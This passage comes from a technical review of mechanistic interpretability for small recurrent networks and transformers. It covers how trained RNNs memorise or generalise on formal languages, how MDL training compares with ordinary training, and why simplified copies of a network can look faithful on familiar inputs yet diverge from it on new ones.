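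The theory also offers a reason for the tree stage. The hidden state for a longer string depends on more applications of the same weights, so training moves it faster. Two states that will eventually merge can first move apart because one moves faster. In the experiment, this happened more often when the two strings differed more in length.

Van Rossem and Saxe report that all 103,460 merged pairs of strings agreed on every possible future output, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two strings with the same hidden state get the same output, so in a network that fits its training data, any merged pair must have the same parity. Two strings with the same parity also agree after every continuation. The perfect agreement therefore follows from the zero training loss and would hold under any theory of why states merge.

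Merging states is also unusually safe for parity, because two states that give the same answer now will give the same answers after any further symbols. Other languages don't guarantee this, and the data contain few continuations of the longest strings to reveal the difference. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that a finite learned automaton must be correct at every length if the training data include all strings up to the number of states in the correct machine. Their argument requires merged states to be interchangeable, and the 15-state memorising machine is a counterexample to it. That machine is finite and correct on all strings of up to three symbols, which meets the condition because the correct machine has only two states, yet it can fail on the fourth symbol.

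Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results on randomly generated automata with up to seven states, and with tanh units instead of ReLU, so the pattern is not limited to parity. They acknowledge that their model treats each pair of states in isolation and leaves out noise, weight penalties and the effects of architecture.

### Counting up to 72

Many networks learn something between a lookup table and a general rule. The LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ counted well beyond their training range before their counts drifted. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested whether better training could prevent this. They trained LSTMs with three hidden units to predict the next symbol in such strings, using 3,360 configurations that varied the amount of data, the random seed, the starting weights and the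 methods for preventing memorisation.

The best network learned from strings with n up to 21. It was right about every string up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it accepted strings with one b missing. Lan and colleagues chose it for its low loss on strings with n from 22 to 71, so its success in that range is not a fully independent test.

On all strings up to n = 1,500, this network got 77.3% of its predictions right from the first b onwards, where only one symbol can come next. If it failed on every string above n = 72, it got only 4.8% of the strings completely right. This score can be much too high as a measure of whether a network has learned the task. A network that predicted another b after every b would never find the end of a string, but it would score 99.87% because it would make only one mistake per string.

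In the trained network, one memory cell rises with the a's and falls with the b's. At n = 73, it doesn't reach the full count and ends slightly below zero. The role of the other two cells is unclear. "The network counts" is a fair summary for short strings, but an explanation has to include the exact size of each step to predict the failure at 73.

### Why ordinary training stops short

Lan and colleagues also hand-built an LSTM of the same size that is correct for every n. It is a saturated counter whose gate weights are multiples of 127. They used it to test whether training would favour a perfect solution if it reached one.

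They compared several training objectives. One is the plain prediction loss. Two add a penalty on large weights, which is meant to discourage memorisation: L1 adds up the sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. The last follows the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which favours the network that minimises

bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data, given the network

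In the parity example, the two-state machine takes 6 bits to describe, one for each of its four transitions and two answers. The tree takes 135 bits, because it has 30 transitions of 4 bits each and 15 one-bit answers. Listing the 15 answers takes 15 bits. The machine is already the shortest description, and the gap widens as the data grows. For all strings of up to ten symbols, the list takes 2,047 bits and the machine still takes 6.

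For the LSTMs, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. A weight of 731/1,000 takes about 40 bits, while the much larger weight 127 takes fewer than 20. The table gives the lowest value of each objective they found close to each network, with the penalties at their lowest strength.

| | Hand-built LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Best LSTM trained without early stopping |
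|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |
| Test accuracy | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |

The three networks have almost the same prediction loss, and the one that generalises worst has a slightly lower loss than the others. Stopping the training early helps because it ends before the loss falls that low. The trained networks score much better than the perfect one under the L1 and L2 penalties, and the perfect network scores best only under MDL.

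The penalties depend partly on the choice of 127. But even with a constant of 20, at which a gate would lose about two billionths of the count per step, the L2 penalty would be roughly 20 times that of the best trained network. Exact counting needs saturated gates, which need large weights, so penalties meant to prevent memorisation also discourage the general solution.

In this experiment, Lan and colleagues examined small regions around a few networks. They acknowledge that a perfect network with smaller penalties could exist elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary training can never find a perfect network. The MDL objective changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it.

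### Small networks with a proof

In an earlier project, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. The algorithm kept a population of 125,000 networks, changed them at random and replaced the ones that had long descriptions. The changes could add or remove units and connections as well as alter weights. For comparison, they also trained 84 configurations of simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs with gradient descent.

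For the first five tasks in the table, the longest strings had n = 14 in the smaller training set and n = 22 in the larger one. On the tasks with a single n, the tests covered the next 1,001 values of n. The addition task used 100 or 400 pairs of numbers for training and 62,500 new pairs for testing.

| Task | MDL, 100 examples | MDL, 500 examples (400 for addition) | Best ordinary RNN, larger training set |
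|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 98.9% | 100% | 98.9% |
| One kind of bracket | 69.9% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Binary addition | 100% | 100% | 79.4% |

The scores for the ordinary networks are easy to misread. On aⁿbⁿ, 99.8% is exactly what a network would score if it never recognised the end of a string, so a network could get this score without counting. On brackets, the 10.8% exaggerates the failure, because the measure requires the network to give every impossible symbol a probability below 0.005. The ordinary network needed an average of 0.93 bits to encode each symbol, fairly close to the best possible value of 0.88.

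The MDL networks are so small that Lan and colleagues could explain them completely. The one for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, which goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. Three output units give the relative probabilities of the next symbol:

- The output for a is 7/3 until the first b arrives, and then it is negative, which counts as zero.
- The output for b is 1 while the counter is above zero and 0 otherwise.
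- The output for the end of the string is always about 0.0000003.

During the a's, the network predicts another a with probability 7/3 out of 10/3, or 0.7, which is correct for these data. When the counter returns to zero, the first two outputs are zero, so the tiny third output receives all the probability. These steps are the same for every n, so Lan and colleagues could prove that the probabilities are right to within one in a million for strings of any length, although the network had learned from only 500 strings.

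A full explanation can also expose a fault that the test missed. The network for brackets scored 100%, but the formulas for its outputs show that it gives an opening bracket a lower probability as the nesting gets deeper. The correct probability is always 0.3, but the network gives 0.33 when one bracket is open and 0.11 when ten are. The test missed this because such deeply nested strings are rare in the test data, and the score only measures whether the network rules out impossible symbols.

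The table shows the network that did best on the test data out of three runs. When Lan and colleagues chose by the training objective instead, the result for aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 500 strings fell to 97.6%. The search failed with two kinds of brackets. The best network it found took 148,497 bits to describe together with the data, while one they had built by hand took 147,804. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes this failure to the search, not the objective.

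These are the closest published cases to a full explanation of an RNN trained on a small data set, but the networks in them did not memorise. Nobody seems to have published a full explanation of a trained RNN that had both saturated and overfitted. The hand-built LSTM is saturated and fully explained, but it was not trained. The trained LSTM that fails at n = 73 is only partly explained. Van Rossem and Saxe could list the states of the parity networks that remained trees, but they did not work out how the weights produce those states.

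### What a memorising network can teach

Networks that have only memorised their data are still worth studying. A network that gives the right answers for 2,000 unrelated strings has to store those answers in its weights and retrieve the right one as the symbols arrive. How it does this is a question about mechanism, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the strings follow a rule. Some tasks have no rule to find. Nothing about the name "Peru" implies that its capital is Lima, so a network that gives the right answer must have memorised it.

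In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained large networks that were not ordinary RNNs to reproduce their input. They then made the networks recurrent by feeding each output back in as the next input, with no new inputs. The training examples became stable fixed points, so repeating the update from a nearby starting point recovered the stored example. They proved this for networks trained on a single example. They also found that networks could store whole sequences, with each item leading to the next.

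Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* argues that interpretability researchers may need to understand overfitting to succeed. Its evidence comes from small non-recurrent networks, which earlier work had studied under the assumption of unlimited data. The argument seems sound for RNNs too, because a researcher who has never seen what memorisation looks like inside a network may well mistake it for a rule the network has learned.

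A memorising network can't show how a network implements a general rule, because it doesn't implement one. Even a perfect account of the 15-state tree contains nothing like the single bit that the parity machine flips at every 1. In van Rossem and Saxe's network, learning the rule meant removing distinctions that the tree depended on, so we can't safely assume that the mechanism for a rule is a tidier version of the one for memorising.

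An explanation of a memorising network can still correctly predict what the network does with new inputs. The weights determine how the network responds to a fourth symbol, so an explanation of the weights also applies to longer strings, and it may correctly predict that the network will fail on them. A list of training strings and their answers can't be used to predict this.

Some networks combine memorisation with a general method. *Grokking revisited* examines an LSTM that adds two numbers modulo 113. According to this analysis, the network has a general method for combining the numbers, but it must learn a separate value for each of the 113 possible sums. It therefore still relies on a table, though one far smaller than a table of all 12,769 pairs. When the training data contained no examples of a particular sum, the network was more likely to get that sum wrong.

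### Telling memorisation from a rule

That experiment suggests one of the most useful checks, retraining the network without a whole category of inputs and then testing it on that category. Leaving out random examples is much less informative, because the network can often handle them using similar examples that remain in the training data.

Testing on longer inputs is another obvious check, but the result depends on the choice of strings and the measure. The LSTM that failed at n = 73 would have passed a test that stopped at n = 70. A network that never finds the end of a string would pass a test that counts only the share of correct symbols. Researchers should therefore include strings that are wrong by a single symbol and compare the network's score with that of a trivial strategy.

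We can also detect memorisation using only hidden states from the training strings. In the parity example, suppose we run the network on 111 but, after the first 1, replace its hidden state with the one that follows 10. The network then reads the remaining two 1s. Both 1 and 10 contain an odd number of 1s, so a parity machine still answers "odd". In the memorising machine, the new state is one level further down the tree, so the last symbol takes the machine past the end and its answer is arbitrary. The two strings must differ in length, because strings of the same length, such as 10 and 01, lead to states at the same level, and swapping those would reveal nothing.

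Showing that a hidden state stores information does not require the network to handle longer strings. If copying the hidden state from a run on one training string into a run on another makes the network give the first string's answer, that state contains the stored information.

None of these checks can guarantee that the network follows a rule at every length, since it might fail on an untested string. A guarantee requires a proof from the weights, like the ones for the MDL networks, or a limit on the number of states. If two finite automata with j and k states differ on any string, they differ on one with at most j + k - 2 symbols. Parity needs only two states, so we could verify any 15-state parity machine by testing all 65,535 binary strings of up to 15 symbols. For a trained RNN, the number of states usually comes from an extracted automaton, so the guarantee depends on how closely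 that automaton matches the network.

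## Does a simplified copy still match the network on new kinds of input?

An automaton extracted from an RNN can agree with it on every string a researcher has checked and disagree on the next one. To measure how much this happens, we can compare the copy with the network on familiar inputs and on a new kind of input:

generalisation gap = agreement on familiar inputs - agreement on new inputs

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the copy and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The gap in agreement therefore shows whether the copy generalises as the network does, not whether the network generalises well.

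Suppose a network has learned the parity rule, but a researcher's copy of it is a 15-state tree that ignores every symbol after the third. The two agree on all strings of up to three symbols and on half of the longer ones, so the gap in agreement between short and long strings is 50 percentage points. If the network instead behaves like the tree and the copy is the two-state parity machine, the gap is the same, but the copy classifies the longer strings correctly and the network gets half of them wrong. A researcher who tested only the copy would wrongly conclude that the network can handle long strings.

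### Brackets in new arrangements

The most systematic measurements of this gap come from transformers, not RNNs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. Unlike an RNN, a transformer carries no hidden state forward. It uses a process called attention, in which it computes a vector called a query at each position, compares it with vectors called keys from the earlier positions, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best.

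The trained networks had two layers and seemed to follow a known hand-written algorithm. The first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second attends to the most recent unclosed bracket, which it finds by its depth. Friedman and colleagues made three kinds of copies by simplifying the attention in the second layer:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
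- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a fixed set of centres, which k-means finds.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the single best match.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | Copies fitted to data | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements from training, with other kinds of brackets | 100% | Agree closely | Agrees closely |
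| New arrangements | Almost 100% | Agree less and do worse | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Agree less and do worse | Does slightly better |

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the reduced copy's predictions matched the network's nearly 100% of the time on the familiar arrangements. They differed considerably on new ones, but Friedman and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a plot.

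The fitted copies failed because they kept coarse features and lost finer ones. The networks strongly represented whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which helps with matching because a bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them. The copies preserved this distinction but blurred the exact depth, so they often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. An eight-dimensional copy did poorly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the network still succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network uses extra directions for deeper levels, and that the copy lacks them because they hardly matter in the training data.

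The one-hot copy failed in the opposite way, by overestimating how well the network generalises. On deeply nested strings, the network sometimes gives the most attention to the right bracket but still makes a mistake because it also gives too much attention to other brackets. One-hot attention removes this interference, so the copy doesn't reproduce these mistakes.

The result for new arrangements is less surprising than it looks, because only short arrangements are likely to occur twice. Five pairs of brackets can be arranged in 42 ways, but 15 pairs can be arranged in almost ten million. The familiar test strings, which had at most 30 symbols, were therefore much shorter than the training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the same source as the training data, almost all had new arrangements, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with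 new arrangements. The fitted copies were thus already unfaithful on ordinary inputs, and testing them on a random sample would have shown this.

The results for depth are better evidence of a real gap between the simplified copies and the network. The one-hot copy matched the network on everything except deeper nesting. The eight-dimensional copy made much the same kinds of mistakes as the network at shallower depths, but different kinds beyond depth ten.

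### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. Each had four layers with four attention heads (attention mechanisms that work in parallel) per layer, and learned from Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The copies simplified one head at a time, and the comparison covered only characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

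On average, the copies agreed with the network more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already occurred in the function than for spaces and Java keywords, which the network can often predict from the characters nearby. The largest gap came from reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16, which left 75% agreement on repeated words in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to help the network copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

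However, there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers to translate commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. They found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but a small, consistent one when the sequences were longer than in training. A copy can therefore match the network on one kind of new input and not on another, so a researcher has to test each kind the explanation is supposed to cover.

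### What changes in a recurrent network

Researchers simplify RNNs in much the same ways, by clustering hidden states or keeping a few directions, and these copies also depend on the data used to fit them. A direction along which activity hardly varies on familiar inputs may determine the output on new ones. For example, the operative dimensions that Krause and colleagues computed from trials with one cue worked poorly on trials with the other. Fitting the copy to more varied data should help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be important for generalisation and still account for little of the variation, so the copy may still lose it.

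Errors spread differently, though. In the bracket experiment, Friedman and colleagues changed only the last attention layer, so a wrong match at one position could not affect the prediction at any other. A copy of an RNN computes each state from its own previous state, so a mistake can affect every later step. Suppose each step adds a new error δ, and the update multiplies existing errors by λ. After t steps, the total error is

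δ × (1 + λ + λ² + ... + λ^(t-1))

If δ = 0.01, the error in the latch with ρ = 2 never exceeds about 0.012, because λ is about 0.17 near the stored value. In a running total, λ is 1, and the error reaches 0.1 after ten steps and 10 after 1,000. In Korsky and Berwick's bracket code, λ is 2 at every closing bracket, and the error reaches about 10 after ten such brackets in a row.

How much a small flaw in a copy matters therefore depends on the network being copied. A copy of a network that counts or keeps a running total can pass every test on short sequences and fail on long ones, even if the original network counts perfectly.

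### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

Neuroscientists often fit an RNN to recordings of brain activity and then analyse it as a copy of the brain circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested whether such copies have the right mechanism, using simulated recurrent networks in place of the brain (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). They recorded only 5% of the units, since real recordings also miss most of a circuit.

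Two of the simulated networks kept a running total of their input in different ways. One was a line attractor, which stores the total along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1. The other passed each signal along a chain of activity patterns. The chain's recurrent matrix has only zero eigenvalues, so no pattern sustains itself and each signal is lost after it reaches the end.

Qian and colleagues fitted a linear model with five variables to each recording, and both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. They then computed a score that earlier work had used to detect line attractors:

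score = log₂(longest time constant / second-longest time constant)

A time constant is roughly how long activity takes to decay in one direction. Scores above 1 had counted as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, meaning activity in one direction decayed at least 64 times more slowly than in any other. That was true of the line attractor but not of the chain.

A toy chain of 100 units shows how such a mistake leads to a generalisation gap. At each step, the first unit takes the input, every other unit takes the previous value of the unit before it, and the output is the sum of all the units. A single input of 1 keeps the output at 1 for 100 steps, then the output drops to 0. A copy with one unit that adds up its inputs matches this network perfectly on sequences of up to 100 steps. On longer sequences, the copy's output still includes inputs from more than 100 steps back,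 which no longer affect the network's output.

Small copies are prone to this mistake because they have too few units for a long chain, so they can produce a long memory only with an eigenvalue close to 1. Qian and colleagues also analysed a very long chain driven by noise, where we observe only a fixed number of units at the far end. The fitted model reproduces the connections between the observed units. But the first observed unit gets its input from an unobserved one, and the model replaces that input with a connection from the first observed unit to itself, with a weight that approaches 1.

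The problem also occurred in networks other than chains and in nonlinear models. In networks with low-rank matrices and only zero eigenvalues, the copies contained false line and plane attractors. Qian and colleagues tried four common fitting methods on low-rank tanh networks. All four gave the wrong attractor structure, and the copies could settle into cycles that the original network did not have. Adding units to the copy to stand in for the unobserved ones did not solve the problem.

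Such copies are sometimes right. Qian and colleagues proved that if a network has a nearly perfect line attractor and symmetric connections, its copy will have one too, even when few of the network's units are observed. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) also reports copies that recovered an oscillation and an approximate ring of stable states from simulated networks. But a line attractor in a copy could be real or an artefact, and we can't tell which from a good fit. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise warns that reproducing neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics.

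Researchers can record every unit in an artificial RNN, which removes one source of the problem, but they still tend to prefer small copies. They commonly choose the smallest number of variables that explains most of the variation. For the two networks that keep a running total, this rule would select at most two variables, which is far too few to represent the chain. Preferring a simple explanation can therefore lead researchers to a false one.

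### Testing a copy by changing the network

Interventions can separate mechanisms that look the same in recordings, but they have to be in the right place. In the 100-unit chain, if we add 1 to the last unit, the output rises for one step and then returns to its old value, whereas the one-unit copy would keep the extra 1 forever. If we add 1 to the first unit instead, the output stays higher for 100 steps, much as it would in the copy. Qian and colleagues call direct perturbation the obvious way to confirm an attractor, but leave open how precisely a researcher must target the perturbation.

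*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared models of a simulated zebrafish circuit using a large push. A model that could use any connections largely missed the true interactions between two groups of neurons, and after the push it oscillated in ways the circuit did not. A model that was given a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths, recovered the interactions and followed the circuit's response closely.

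For trained RNNs, Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a kind of copy that is easier to test this way. Their latent circuit is a small RNN whose units, or nodes, have known roles. The states of the two networks are linked by

y = Qx

where x is the state of the circuit, y is the state of the full network, and each column of Q is the pattern of activity that represents one node. The fitting process adjusts Q and the circuit's weights together, so that the circuit both reproduces the network's activity and performs its task.

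They applied this to a 50-unit RNN that chooses left or right in response to moving coloured dots, based on either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. The circuit had eight nodes, two each for cue, colour, motion and choice. It explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. In the circuit, the cue nodes inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so motion, for example, has little influence when the choice should depend on colour.

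Langdon and Engel did not take the good fit as proof. If the circuit is right, then its recurrent matrix w should also appear inside the full network's recurrent matrix W:

QᵀWQ = w

The two sides had a correlation of 0.89. This correlation is informative because the fitting used only the network's activity and outputs, not its weights.

The same relation translates a change to one connection in the circuit into a change to W. Changing the connection from node j to node i means adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q, which changes many weights slightly. Weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes let colour influence the choices of both the circuit and the full network in trials where only motion should count. Weakening the connection from "red" to "right" made both choose right less often in trials about colour.

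Another experiment shows that a network can contain information that has little effect on its decisions. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the motion from the hidden state, and it found a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant. But pushing the hidden state along the decoder's direction barely affected the network's choices, while a push of the same size along the circuit's motion direction shifted them as expected.

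These interventions are much better tests than agreement on outputs, particularly since the circuit was already fitted to perform the task. Langdon and Engel also report that the circuit predicts the network's activity and choices on inputs outside the fitted distribution. But the interventions only test directions and connections that the circuit describes. These tests could miss a mechanism that lies outside the circuit's eight dimensions and matters only on some other kind of input.

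### Four tests for an explanation

A sound test of a copy therefore needs new kinds of input, interventions on internal states, and a step-by-step comparison that shows where errors begin and whether they build up. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four axioms that make the last two requirements precise. They divide a network into components, such as layers, and require the explanation to have a matching step for each. For an RNN, we can treat each update as a component.

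The axioms need two translations. One, α, turns a network state into an explanation state, such as "odd". The other, γ, turns an explanation state back into numbers the network can use.

| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal states | Component equivalence: translate the network's state, apply one step of the explanation, and compare the result with the network's next state | Prefix equivalence: run the explanation from the start and compare its state with the network's |
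| Compare final answers | Component replaceability: let the explanation perform one step and the network all the others | Prefix replaceability: let the explanation perform every step so far and the network the rest |

Each axiom allows a mismatch on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Passing the one-step tests does not guarantee passing the others, because small errors can add up over many steps. If each of n steps fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the final states could disagree on up to n × ε of inputs. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 100%, so a copy could pass every one-step test and still end in the wrong state on every input.

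Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten conditions, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer check which combinations of true and false satisfy all of them. The simpler of their two descriptions of these neurons lists the combinations that switch each one on, while the more complex one uses decision trees.

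| Description of the neurons | Mismatched internal states | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

These are upper confidence limits for the two prefix tests. The lists predict the neurons much less accurately but preserve the network's answers better, so a researcher who looked only at answers would choose the description that matches the neurons less closely.

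A perfect match between internal states doesn't show that a simplified copy is faithful either. Palumbo and colleagues found that the explanation of the first layer identified every condition in the test data correctly, ignoring the order of each condition's two parts. But replacing that layer with the explanation changed 4.2% of the answers, so the network must use some information that the explanation leaves out.

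### What passing does not prove

Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One reason is that the results depend on translations the researcher chooses. In the second layer, they counted a neuron as on if its activation exceeded 0.5, but set it to 2 when translating back into the network. Without this boost, the share of changed answers for the decision trees rose from 1.3% to 24.9%.

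The choice also mattered when they tested a well-known explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Its intermediate values are continuous, so they had to decide which values to treat as equal. When they ignored differences that had no effect on later steps, the explanation matched perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the internal states of one component failed to match on every input.

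The axioms also apply to only one distribution of inputs at a time, so a copy that passes them on familiar data may still fail on new data. We can check this by repeating all four tests on each new kind of input without changing the copy or the translations. The increase in ε is the generalisation gap for that test. Rare failures remain hard to find. If a test finds no mismatches in 80,000 formulas, we can be 95% confident only that the true mismatch rate is below about one in 27,000.

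An explanation can even pass all four tests with no errors and still miss how the network works. For example, the two-state parity machine can serve as an explanation of the network that solves parity by counting every 1. Here α translates even counts into "even" and odd counts into "odd", and γ translates "even" back into 0 and "odd" back into 1. The states match after every symbol. If the parity machine replaces the network for some steps, the network continues from a count of 0 or 1 and still gives the right answer.

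But the network keeps a count that the explanation omits, and the count will fail on a long enough string. For example, a count stored as a 32-bit floating-point number stops increasing at 16,777,216, which is even. The four tests would not reveal this on shorter strings, because γ only writes a 0 or a 1 into the network. A researcher could find the fault without a string of 16 million symbols by setting the count to 16,777,216 and giving the network one more 1. The parity machine would switch to "odd", but the network would still output "even".

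## Do larger and separately trained networks use the same mechanisms?

An explanation that passes every test for one trained RNN may be wrong for another that learned the same task but is larger, has a different architecture or started from different random weights. Toy networks can help us understand ordinary ones only if their mechanisms stay the same across at least some of these differences.

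### Storing a sequence by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison across sizes. A GRU reads up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then a marker, and must repeat the symbols in order. Each symbol it produces becomes its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units, five of each size, on a million sequences. The smallest repeated 95% of the test sequences perfectly, and those with 128 units or more repeated all of them perfectly.

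The smallest networks keep all the symbols in the same units and mark each one's position by its magnitude. In a toy version of this code, the first symbol has a scale of 1, and each later symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. After the sequence bac, the state is

h = 1 × b + 0.4 × a + 0.16 × c

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The output layer picks the symbol with the largest weight, b. When b comes back as an input, the network subtracts it, which leaves 0.4 × a + 0.16 × c, so the next output is a. Subtracting 0.4 × a leaves only c. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each symbol only by peeling off the ones before it.

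The code also works for repeated symbols. After baa, the state is b + 0.56 × a. Once the network has subtracted b, it outputs a and subtracts 0.4 × a, and the remaining 0.16 × a makes it output a again. The factor must be below 0.5 so that the later symbols together weigh less than the current one. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence abbb would give b a total weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, and the network would wrongly output b first.

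The trained networks produce these scales with their update gates. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the state with less weight than the last.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the networks store each symbol, using a different intervention on the state after the last symbol for each hypothesis. The first is that every position has its own directions in the state. If so, copying the values along those directions from a run on another sequence should change only that position's symbol in the output. The second is similar, but gives each pair of neighbouring symbols its own directions. The third is that the network encodes position by magnitude, so the vectors for symbols x and y are the same at every position and only their scale depends on the position j. Replacing x with y at position j should then require adding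 a multiple of y - x. The table shows how often each intervention had the intended effect.

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks support only the magnitude hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues classify the 128-unit networks as having linear storage, but even the intervention on pairs worked only about half the time at that size.

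In the largest networks, the gates close sharply and at different positions for different units, so each position gets its own part of the state. The magnitude intervention fits a separate scale for every unit, which lets it imitate this pattern fairly well. The last row therefore doesn't show that the largest networks also use magnitude, because the same intervention can succeed on two quite different mechanisms.

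Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the dimensions for linear storage. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations (they give 300), but a state with 64 units has only 64 dimensions. However, size seems to be only part of the reason. In a control experiment, they trained 64-unit networks without feeding the outputs back in. The networks still repeated every sequence, and the intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time. So 64 units are enough for linear storage, and networks of this size use magnitude only when the feedback lets them remove one symbol at a time.

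Saturation would destroy the magnitude code, because a gate that is exactly 0 or 1 can't scale a symbol by 0.4, and a unit limited to -1, 0 and +1 can't record that b has more weight than a. Nine symbols from a set of 30 take about 44 bits, and even 48 saturated units can hold 48 bits. Saturated networks would therefore have enough capacity, but training found a graded solution. The largest networks, with their sharply closing gates, look more like saturated GRUs than the smallest ones do. On this task, a researcher who studied only the small networks would get the wrong idea of the large ones.

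The code can return symbols only in order or in reverse. Csordás and colleagues are unsure whether networks trained on more complex tasks would benefit from it.

### What different architectures share

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared architectures on three tasks: storing three bits, producing sine waves of different frequencies, and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, one for each combination of four architectures (simple RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated network), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units, four strengths of penalty on large weights, and 30 random seeds.

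They compared the networks in two ways. The first compares geometry, meaning how the hidden states lie relative to one another. They kept the directions that account for most of the variation in each network's activity, then looked for linear combinations that make the two networks' activities as similar as possible, and used the average correlation as the score.

The second comparison uses the networks' fixed points. On the three-bit task, the researchers started each network 100 times from very close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gives a graph in which the nodes are fixed points and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one to another. By this measure, two networks are similar if their graphs are similar, even if their activity has different shapes.

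The geometry differed systematically between architectures and activation functions, but the fixed points differed much less. On each task, most networks had the arrangement known from simple RNNs. For example, they had eight stable points with saddles between them on the three-bit task, and a line of approximate fixed points on the running-total task.

The way the networks stored the total differed somewhat between architectures. Simple RNNs stored it along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, whereas gated networks spread it over many such directions. A linear approximation that keeps only one direction would therefore work for a simple RNN but lose part of the total in a GRU or LSTM.

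These results also show that geometry can be a misleading measure of similarity. On the task with noisy signals, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks, so the score reflected the activation function more than training.

However, the method is biased towards finding agreement. It can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. These were fewer than 10% of the population, but they are the networks most likely to work differently. The main comparisons also group networks by architecture and activation function, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size.

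### Several solutions to one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even within one architecture. They trained 400 simple RNNs with 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and then, 20 to 50 steps later, a "set" pulse. It must then wait the same number of steps before producing a "go" pulse.

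Some networks measured the two intervals in different parts of their state space, while others used the same path for both. In these networks, the state moved after "ready" along a path that took 50 steps, the longest interval in training. If "set" arrived after 40 steps, the state was 10 steps from the end of the path, and the "set" pulse sent it back to the point 40 steps from the end. In both cases, the network produced "go" when the state reached the end.

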